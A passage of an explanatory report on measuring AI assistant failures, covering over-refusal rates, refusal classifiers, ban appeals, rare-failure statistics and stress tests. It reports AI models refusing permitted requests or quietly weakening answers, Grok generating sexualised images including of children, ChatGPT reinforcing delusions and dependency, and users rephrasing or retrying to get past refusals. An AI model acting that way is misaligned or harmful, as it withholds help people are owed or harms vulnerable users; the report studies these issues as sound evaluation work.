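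These forecasts concern what agents do while working for OpenAI's employees, so they do not estimate how often ChatGPT gives the public prohibited answers. The method also requires comparing the forecasts with public use, which nobody can do yet when a system card comes out on the day of release. For that comparison, OpenAI would have to publish the later rates for the same categories, using the same graders, as it did for GPT-5.4.

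### ChatGPT's answers to people in distress

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 mostly describe users rather than answers. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

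According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's tests with prompts about suicide, the share of responses that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91%. The gain was larger for prompts about psychosis, where the share rose to 92%.

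These results imply that failures fell by 61% for suicide and 89% for psychosis. Both figures are outside the 65–80% reduction OpenAI announced, so that range presumably comes from a different measurement. A percentage reduction also doesn't show how common failures were before or after the change. A 65% cut could take them from 30% of responses to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%.

The deployment simulation study provides rates from real use. In March 2026, graders flagged 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. OpenAI had estimated in 2025 that about 10 of every 100,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If both figures applied to the same traffic, ChatGPT would have responded badly to about half of the messages showing such signs, compared with 8% in the tests.

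The real failure rate may be far from half. The two figures cover different models and months, and the graders may have flagged conversations that the earlier method would not have counted as showing signs of psychosis. Four mistaken flags per 100,000 responses would account for most of the 5.2. To find out how well ChatGPT responds to people in distress, OpenAI would need to identify their messages in one random sample and label the answers to them.

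OpenAI said in 2025 that it had cut failures related to emotional reliance by about 80%. In the later study, responses that encouraged harmful dependency were two and a half times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. The simulation had forecast a slight decrease.

### An outside estimate of Grok's sexualised images

Outsiders can sample some of the output of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because it publicly posts the photo edits that users request on the social network X. In late December 2025, huge numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis.

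The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) uses a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate how many of the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised. The last column of the table is calculated from the sample size and covers only sampling error.

| | Images in sample | Share of sample | Estimated total | 95% confidence interval |
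|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3.0 million | 2.97–3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | about 19,000–28,000 |

An AI model labelled the images. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. CCDH gives its F1 score as 95%, but this does not show whether the model flagged too many images or too few. The true share of sexualised images is

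true share = measured share × precision / recall

If precision and recall are equal, false positives and false negatives cancel out and the estimate is right. But an F1 score of 95% is also consistent with perfect recall and 90.5% precision, or with perfect precision and 90.5% recall. The true share could be anywhere from 59% to 72%, or 2.7 to 3.3 million images. Labelling uncertainty is therefore about ten times as large as sampling error here.

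Researchers were more cautious in their estimate for children. They checked by hand each image that the AI-assisted search found, and counted it only if the person was clearly under 18. This removes false positives, but the true number is higher than the estimate if the search missed any images.

The definition is a more serious limitation than the labelling. CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as images showing sexual poses or sexual fluids, so an ordinary beach photo would qualify. It did not examine the users' requests or the original photos, so, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images in just 11 days* noted, it could not tell whether the person had consented or whether the original was already sexualised. The three million images may therefore include consensual ones.

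The sample also does not directly measure harmful compliance. X said in mid-January that it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for images of real people in clothing such as bikinis. To apply that rule to the sample, labellers would need to know whether each image showed a real person. To calculate how often Grok complied, they would also need the requests it refused.

Two other groups reached broadly similar results. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

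AI Forensics analyzed more than 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It found that 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. This suggests about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the 41% figure. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it also includes men and sexual poses. AI Forensics checked its labels by hand on 100 images, but a sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

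Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution because CCDH relied on an AI labeller. X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data from X for earlier research. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Musk said he was not aware of Grok producing any "naked underage images". CCDH's estimate does not contradict this, because its definition includes children in swimwear and underwear.

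Outside samples can also show whether new safeguards work. In AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to below 10% by 13–14 January. Existing images were removed more slowly, and on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. All of these measurements cover only what Grok posted publicly, while its app and website continued to produce sexual images in private.

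## Measuring unnecessary refusal in real use, and what complaints and appeals add

Refusals are easier to find than harmful answers because an assistant usually tells the user that it won't help. It is harder to judge whether a refusal was unnecessary. Many published refusal rates include both justified and mistaken refusals. Others separate the two but are based on prompts that researchers chose, so they don't show how often users are refused unnecessarily.

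### Finding a refusal and judging it

Searching for typical refusal phrases gives only a rough count of refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases at the start of responses with judgements of what each response did. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, so the search gave it a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judgements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 declines in a more conversational way, so the search gave it a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judgements. The search therefore made GPT-5 mini look almost five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5, when the judgements showed it was less than twice as likely.

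AI graders do better, but they also disagree. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used two AI graders to find refusals in public chat logs, and they agreed on 89% of responses. If an assistant refused only 5% of requests, disagreement on 11% of responses would leave its refusal rate very uncertain.

The labeller then has to decide what the policy called for, using the request and the conversation before it. A question about disabling a car alarm may deserve an answer if the user has just described being locked out of their own car. The sampling plan in the worked example hid the assistant's response until the labeller had made this decision. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues asked about 480 people how ethically appropriate chatbot responses were. What the chatbot did explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. This suggests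 that seeing the response could sway a labeller's decision. Trained labellers with a written policy may be less easily swayed, but a company can test this by showing the response to only half of them.

The assistant's own explanation is also poor evidence of why it refused. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found that the reasons ChatGPT gave for refusing were not always correct. Some refusals have nothing to do with safety. An assistant without internet access is right to decline to open a web page, and a labeller should record the refusal as a product limitation.

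### Answers that withhold help without refusing

Refusals range from a bare "no" to a long explanation with suggestions for what to ask instead, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Many responses fall between refusing and helping, such as one that lists a medicine's side effects but leaves out the dose the user also asked for.

A response sometimes withholds one detail but provides another that is just as sensitive. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses of this kind as harmful, even when they discouraged drug use. The same response might be correct under a policy that favours reducing harm to people who will inject anyway.

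Needless warnings are a milder problem, because the user still gets the answer. A labeller can record them separately and use "partial refusal" only when the warning replaces some of the help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also separates "wet blanket" responses from over-refusal.

The hardest unnecessary refusal to detect is an answer that the model has deliberately made less useful. A vague reply to a chemistry question could mean that the model withheld information or that it couldn't give a better answer. To find out which, a company could run the request several times with and without the detail that made it look suspicious, and have a chemist compare the answers without knowing which version each came from. If the answers to the innocent-looking version are consistently better, the model could have given the original user a better answer.

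A company can also weaken an answer by switching models. On most interfaces, when safety software flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user may get a weaker answer without any refusal, so a search for refusals would miss it. The company's logs record the switch, and labellers could judge a sample of these requests as they would judge refusals.

### Refusal rates on test sets

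Tests of unnecessary refusal go back to XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, and OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues. Both use harmless requests that look like dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest has become too easy to reveal much about current models. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, or one to seven prompts each.

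Anthropic uses its own benign prompts, which cover 16 sensitive policy areas in seven languages. The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 gives these refusal rates:

| Model | Through the developer interface | On Claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | – |

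These figures measure unnecessary refusals as a share of prompts that Anthropic chose. Real users ask about sensitive subjects less often, and in ways the prompts may not cover. The test also counts only prompts the model "declined to engage" with, so a response that engaged but left out half the answer would probably not count as a refusal.

The second column is higher because Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, adds standing instructions that make the model more cautious. On a matching set of harmful prompts, those instructions cut Fable 5.1's failures from 5.3% to 0.5%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the proportion of harmful to harmless requests. Suppose the rates held in real use and users made 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless but sensitive ones. The instructions would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause 34 unnecessary refusals. With the same number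 of harmful requests but 100,000 harmless ones, they would cause 340 unnecessary refusals.

Anthropic ran these tests without the separate safety software it uses in production, which can greatly raise the refusal rate. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult part of OR-Bench, *Door-in-the-Face* found that Opus 5 refused 6.2% of prompts and that a classifier blocked a further 17.4% before the model could answer. The classifier therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the apparent refusals. The combined rate of 23.6% is about 260 times the 0.09% in Anthropic's table. Harder prompts explain part of the gap, since the model's own refusal rate was also far above 0.09%.

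The ranking of models can change too. Fable 5.1 has the lowest refusal rates in the table, but Anthropic says the model's cyber safeguards are more likely to block requests than those of Opus 5. A programmer who chose Fable 5.1 because of the table could therefore run into more refusals than with Opus 5.

### Refusal rates in real traffic

Anthropic has published refusal figures from production traffic for its constitutional classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a written list of permitted and prohibited content.

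Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version of the classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That figure excludes refusals Claude would have made anyway. The increase amounts to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. If Claude refused 1.5% of conversations without the classifiers and 1.88% with them, comparing two samples of 5,000 would have a margin of error of about ±0.5 points, so the true increase could be zero or twice the estimate.

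Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a newer version on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The newer version flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That figure includes both justified and mistaken refusals, but excludes refusals that Claude itself wrote.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the results, calls the same 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged queries were harmless. But almost all queries are harmless, so even if every flag was a mistake, the classifier would have flagged only about 0.05% of harmless queries, or 50 in every 100,000.

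The announcement also claims an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares 0.05% of queries with the earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points in conversations. Cunningham and colleagues themselves report a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic for a system of the earlier design, which would make the drop about a third.

Their results also show that a rate from one source of conversations may not hold for another. They set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

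Anthropic came closer to measuring unnecessary refusals in its work on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. It sampled real cyber-related sessions with two earlier models, had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of them each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The policy permits defensive work, so if the grader was right, every block was unnecessary. The measurement covers only cybersecurity, and only blocks by the safeguard software.

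Public chat logs give much higher refusal rates, mainly because researchers selected conversations where refusals were likely. *User Misconceptions* found at least one refusal in 138 of 450 programming conversations from WildChat, or 30.7%. The researchers had picked these conversations because the users seemed to misunderstand what ChatGPT could do, and many of the refusals were for things it could not do. Kireyev analyzed only prompts that OpenAI's moderation software scored as at least slightly risky. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, refused 68% of them.

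| Measurement | Conversations | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| First constitutional classifiers | 5,000 random conversations with Claude | +0.38 points | Added refusals |
| Newer constitutional classifiers | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | All refusals by one safeguard |
| Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards | Real sessions judged defensive | Below Fable 5, above Opus 5 | Unnecessary blocks in one field |
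| *User Misconceptions* | 450 selected programming conversations | 30.7% | All refusals, including inability |
| Kireyev | Risky prompts to Llama-2-13b-chat | 68% | All refusals |

None of these is the rate of unnecessary refusal across an assistant's ordinary traffic. The sampling plan in the worked example would measure that rate if the sample included refusals from every layer of the product.

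### Ratings, retries and departures after a refusal

People can often appeal when a platform removes their post, but they usually can't when an assistant refuses their question. Anthropic's appeal form, for example, is for people who have lost their accounts. Companies can still learn from what users do after a refusal, although each kind of behavior is a biased signal in its own way.

Ratings mostly show that people dislike being refused. Stefan Pasch analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to Kireyev's summary of the study, models won 36% of comparisons in general but only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds. The votes do not separate necessary refusals from unnecessary ones, and a person who asks for something dangerous has little reason to vote for the model that refused.

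Users may even prefer a false answer to a refusal. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. An explanation can therefore improve a refusal's rating without making the refusal more justified.

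A user who rephrases a refused request may be clearing up a misunderstanding or trying to get around the rules. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations that Kireyev studied, 78% of the messages people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. About 17% used tactics typical of jailbreaks, compared with fewer than 5% after the model had complied. Empty messages made up 41% of all follow-ups. They made the model try again and often produced what it had just refused.

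If users who try again after a refusal are more likely to want something prohibited, retries will understate the share of refusals that were mistakes. In the worked example of an assistant, 61% of refusals were unnecessary. If 20% of the users it wrongly refused tried again, and 60% of those it rightly refused did, only 34% of the retried refusals would be unnecessary. As with appeals, labelling a random sample of refusals avoids this bias, but retries can help a company decide where to label more.

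Some users leave after a refusal. Those who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whether the model refuses or answers, so directly comparing how often people continue after each would be misleading. Because models write with some randomness, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared what users did next in such cases, adjusting for the prompt's content and risk score. Before adjustment, users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. After adjustment, the difference was about 3 points and no longer statistically clear.

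The study had enough data for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with a larger share of risky conversations, so the effect depends on who is asking as well as on the model.

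The method assumes that the adjustment captures everything that affects both refusals and departures. It covers only English conversations, from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and does not measure whether a user came back the next day. Even a perfect estimate would count the departure of a student with a harmless question the same as that of someone planning a fraud. Kireyev warns against using the method to maximise engagement, since a company could reduce departures by answering requests it should refuse.

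Public complaints add detail that ratings and departures lack. In *I used to love Claude*, a column for Android Authority, Grush (2026) wrote that Claude increasingly mistook his requests for something more nefarious than he intended. He was already considering switching to Google's Gemini. One columnist's experience cannot show how common the problem is, but Anthropic could check whether it had increased by labelling refusals from the weeks he described and from a month earlier. A count of complaints would be less useful because it also rises with the number of users and with press coverage.

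### Worsening sentiment as a sign of failure

OpenAI has tried to find failures that users do not report by looking for points in ChatGPT conversations where the user's sentiment worsened. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models, which OpenAI calls AI judges, searched past conversations for these points and checked whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might have caused the change. The models explained each problem, quoted evidence from the conversation, and grouped similar cases. OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it.

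Conversations in which sentiment worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one case, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells. The user lost all their data and complained. In another, it ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. A labeller who saw only one of those messages would probably find nothing wrong.

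A twofold difference in likelihood is modest, and Sheahan does not publish the underlying rates. Suppose sentiment worsens in 50,000 of a million conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reviewers who read only the 50,000 would find 1,000 violations and miss the other 9,500. They would find violations faster than in a random sample, but they could not estimate the overall rate from those conversations alone.

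The finding covers Model Spec violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how well sentiment detects unnecessary refusals. A correct refusal can upset a user as much as a mistaken one, and harmful compliance rarely upsets the user who asked for it. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, although the message looked like a possible romance scam. The judges found it only because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

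A judge may also be more likely to report a fault when the user is angry, which would inflate the difference between the two groups of conversations. OpenAI compared judges with human experts on a test set and found that GPT-5 performed better than two older models. But the test set had a higher proportion of bad behaviour than ordinary traffic, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what the judges flag in real use.

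### Account bans and appeals at Anthropic

People can appeal when Anthropic bans their account, and the company publishes the totals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's data. Those for 2024 come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The last three columns are calculated from the totals.

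| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals, as share of bans | Reversed, as share of appeals | Reversed, as share of bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

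Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. As with a platform's removal count, the total alone doesn't explain the increase. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, breaching its terms of service, or signing up from a country it doesn't serve. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often people use Claude for harm, and it doesn't measure how often Claude helps them do so.

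The reversals are more informative. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, while the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made proportionally more mistakes as it banned more accounts, reviewed appeals more generously, or reversed one large batch of mistaken bans.

If every reversed ban was a mistake, at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong, ignoring appeals carried over between periods. The true share could be much higher. If only 30% of wrongly banned users appealed and Anthropic reversed the ban in every such case, it would have wrongly banned about 140,000 accounts, or 1.2% of those it banned. If many of the banned accounts were fake, the overall rate could also hide how often Anthropic bans ordinary users by mistake, as with Facebook's account bans. Relabelling a random sample of bans would give a better estimate.

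No AI Lockout points out that a public post can sometimes get a platform to reconsider after a private appeal has failed. That favours people with a large audience, and the published totals do not show how many reversals happened this way.

### Requests that people stop making

Refusals can also hide the harm they do by discouraging people from asking. If an assistant keeps refusing someone's questions about medicines, that person may learn to use a search engine instead. Those questions then no longer appear in the logs, and the measured rate of unnecessary refusal falls.

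The assistant in the earlier example refuses 10% of permitted questions on subjects such as drug doses and 0.1% of the rest. If it receives 100,000 permitted requests a week, 2,000 of them on such subjects, it makes 298 unnecessary refusals, or 0.3%. If frustrated users then ask only half as many of these questions, it makes 198 unnecessary refusals in 99,000 requests, or 0.2%. The rate falls by a third because some people have stopped asking it these questions, although the assistant is no better.

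Kireyev's method cannot detect this because it measures only whether someone sends another message in the same conversation. A company could compare what new and long-standing users ask about, but people's needs also change over time. It could survey current and former users about what they no longer ask. Or it could stop refusing one type of harmless question for a random group of users and see whether they gradually ask such questions more often than everyone else.

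Test sets are useful here because their prompts stay the same when users start asking different questions. If users ask fewer dose questions, the refusal rate in real use can fall without the assistant improving, and a test would show that it still refuses 10% of them.

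## Rare and severe failures

A random sample can measure common failures such as unnecessary refusals, but the worst failures may be so rare that no sample of practical size contains one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a sample of 1 million conversations contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. An assistant with 10 million conversations a day would fail this way about once a day.

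### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose labellers check n random responses and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

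If 100,000 random responses contain no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3 / 100,000, or 0.003%. An assistant that gives 10 million responses a day could still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million random responses with no failures.

The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such effects look more common than they are.

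The limit can also be too low if labellers miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader has recall r, the limit becomes 3 / (n × r), so it doubles if the grader catches only half the failures. For OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4, the rule of three would have given a limit of about 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues calculated a limit of 3 per 100,000 by allowing for behaviours that the audit might overlook.

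Measuring a rare failure takes even more data than ruling out a common one. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 10 million samples.

Small tests can still provide good evidence about common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers how well a test of 520 prompts with no failures distinguishes a given failure rate from one half as high. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so passing the test is weak evidence for the lower of those two rates.

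### Making rare failures easier to find

Sampling risky conversations more heavily and reweighting the results reduces the number of labels needed, but only if the company's software can detect the risk. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1 billion conversations contain a catastrophic failure, and the software flags 1 million conversations, including 90 of the failures. Labelling 100,000 flagged conversations would reveal about nine failures, which would give the company a good estimate of the minimum rate. Labelling 1 million unflagged conversations would almost certainly reveal none of the remaining ten. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3 per million for unflagged conversations, 30 times the true overall rate.

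Reweighting also assumes that past conversations can trigger the failure. Williams and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold if the new model has new abilities or tools.

A failure can also be rare because a model answers the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

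Angell and colleagues estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples by adjusting the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples.

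This method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial assistants. It also relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and the researchers tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require an unsafe version of the model. The original model writes partial answers, and the method devotes more of its samples to continuing those that look most likely to end in failure.

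Kim and colleagues instead search for the prompts that cause most of the failures. In one arithmetic problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. They learned which values caused errors and tested those more often, which reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. They could do this because they had a complete list of the possible problems, which nobody has for real conversations.

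### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

A company can also use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a given failure, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

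Let Q(n) be the probability of failure that only 1 prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where the fit determines the constants c and k. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks −log Q by the same proportion.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the failure, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Another fall of a quarter gives 2.25 for 1 prompt in 10,000, or a probability of about 0.6%. A third gives about 1.69 for 1 prompt in 100,000, or about 2%. After testing only 1,000 prompts, the company would expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the failure about one time in 50.

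Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, so a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, because an underestimate can leave a real failure undetected.

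Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts using their own estimates of harmful answers. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both parts. This made the task easier than forecasting risks on new subjects.

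Both studies assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to misuse a model may change their prompts in response to its answers.

### What stress tests can show

In a stress test, people or software search for prompts that make a model fail. One reproducible failure proves that the failure is possible, which a random sample with no failures can't rule out. The test doesn't measure how often users will encounter the failure, because its prompts are chosen to cause failures. Even if 60% of attacks succeed, the failure could be extremely rare among ordinary users.

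A stress test that finds nothing is useful only if it would probably have broken an unsafe model and failed to break a safe one. In an example from Kaur, testers break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One unsuccessful attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the unsafe model instead failed on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. If testers could break both models 90% of the time, an unsuccessful attempt would not help them tell which one they had. In practice, testers rarely know these success rates.

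### When a few users cause most failures

An average rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 harmful answers in 10 million responses, or 10 per 100,000. If 100 persistent users receive 5,000 of the responses, and 900 of those are harmful, their rate is 18%, while everyone else's is about 1 per 100,000. Banning the 100 users would cut harmful answers by 90%, as long as they did not return with new accounts.

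Someone who wants a harmful answer can also keep trying. If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing one, sending it 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Rewording a question can produce a harmful answer much faster. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 rewordings of the question, none designed as an attack, the highest chance was 19%. Users who find a prompt that works can reuse and share it, so a sample with no harmful answers one month is weak evidence about the next.

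### Weighting failures by severity

A single failure, such as the ChatGPT macro that deleted a user's data, can matter more to the person affected than a low average rate. A severity-weighted rate takes differences in harm into account by giving worse failures more weight:

severity-weighted rate = Σ (weight × failure rate)

The sum runs over each level of severity. In this invented example, a serious failure counts as much as 100 minor ones:

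| | Weight | Month A | Month B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor failures per 100,000 responses | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Serious failures per 100,000 responses | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Unweighted total** | – | 50.5 | 31 |
| **Severity-weighted rate** | – | 100 | 130 |

The unweighted total falls by 39%, but the severity-weighted rate rises by 30% because serious failures double. If a serious failure counted as only 10 minor ones, the weighted rate would fall from 55 to 40. The weighted rate rises only when a serious failure counts as more than 40 minor ones.

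The choice of weights is a value judgement, because no measurement can establish how many insults are as bad as one set of working instructions for a poison. Using an unweighted total is also a value judgement, because it counts one insult as equal to one set of instructions. A company can publish the rate for each level of severity and show how the total changes under different weights, so that readers can apply their own.

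Large weights also magnify uncertainty. Suppose the company adds a category for catastrophic failures, with a weight of 10,000, and finds none in 1 million responses. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per 100,000. Multiplied by the weight, that could add as much as 3,000 to a weighted rate of about 100, so the total would depend mostly on a failure that nobody had observed.

An alternative is to estimate the probability that a response exceeds a chosen level of severity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for excessively long or repetitive answers. For length, the method finds the prompts that produce the longest answers, generates variations of them, and repeats the process. If each round kept the top tenth, three rounds would reach answers with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needs as few as 200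 responses and works without access to the model's weights. But it uses artificially generated prompts, and the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Choosing a unit for agents

An agent's failure rate depends heavily on whether the company counts actions, tasks or hours. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks, each with 200 tool calls and two hours of work. It takes one harmful action in each of 20 tasks.

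| Unit | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Action | 2,000,000 | 1 per 100,000 actions |
| Task | 10,000 | 1 per 500 tasks |
| Hour | 20,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours |

The rate per task is most useful to someone deciding whether to give the agent a job, while the rate per hour helps a company plan how many people it needs to supervise its agents. If a new version takes twice as many actions per task but is just as reliable per action, the rate per task roughly doubles. If the agent works twice as fast without becoming more reliable, the rate per hour doubles.

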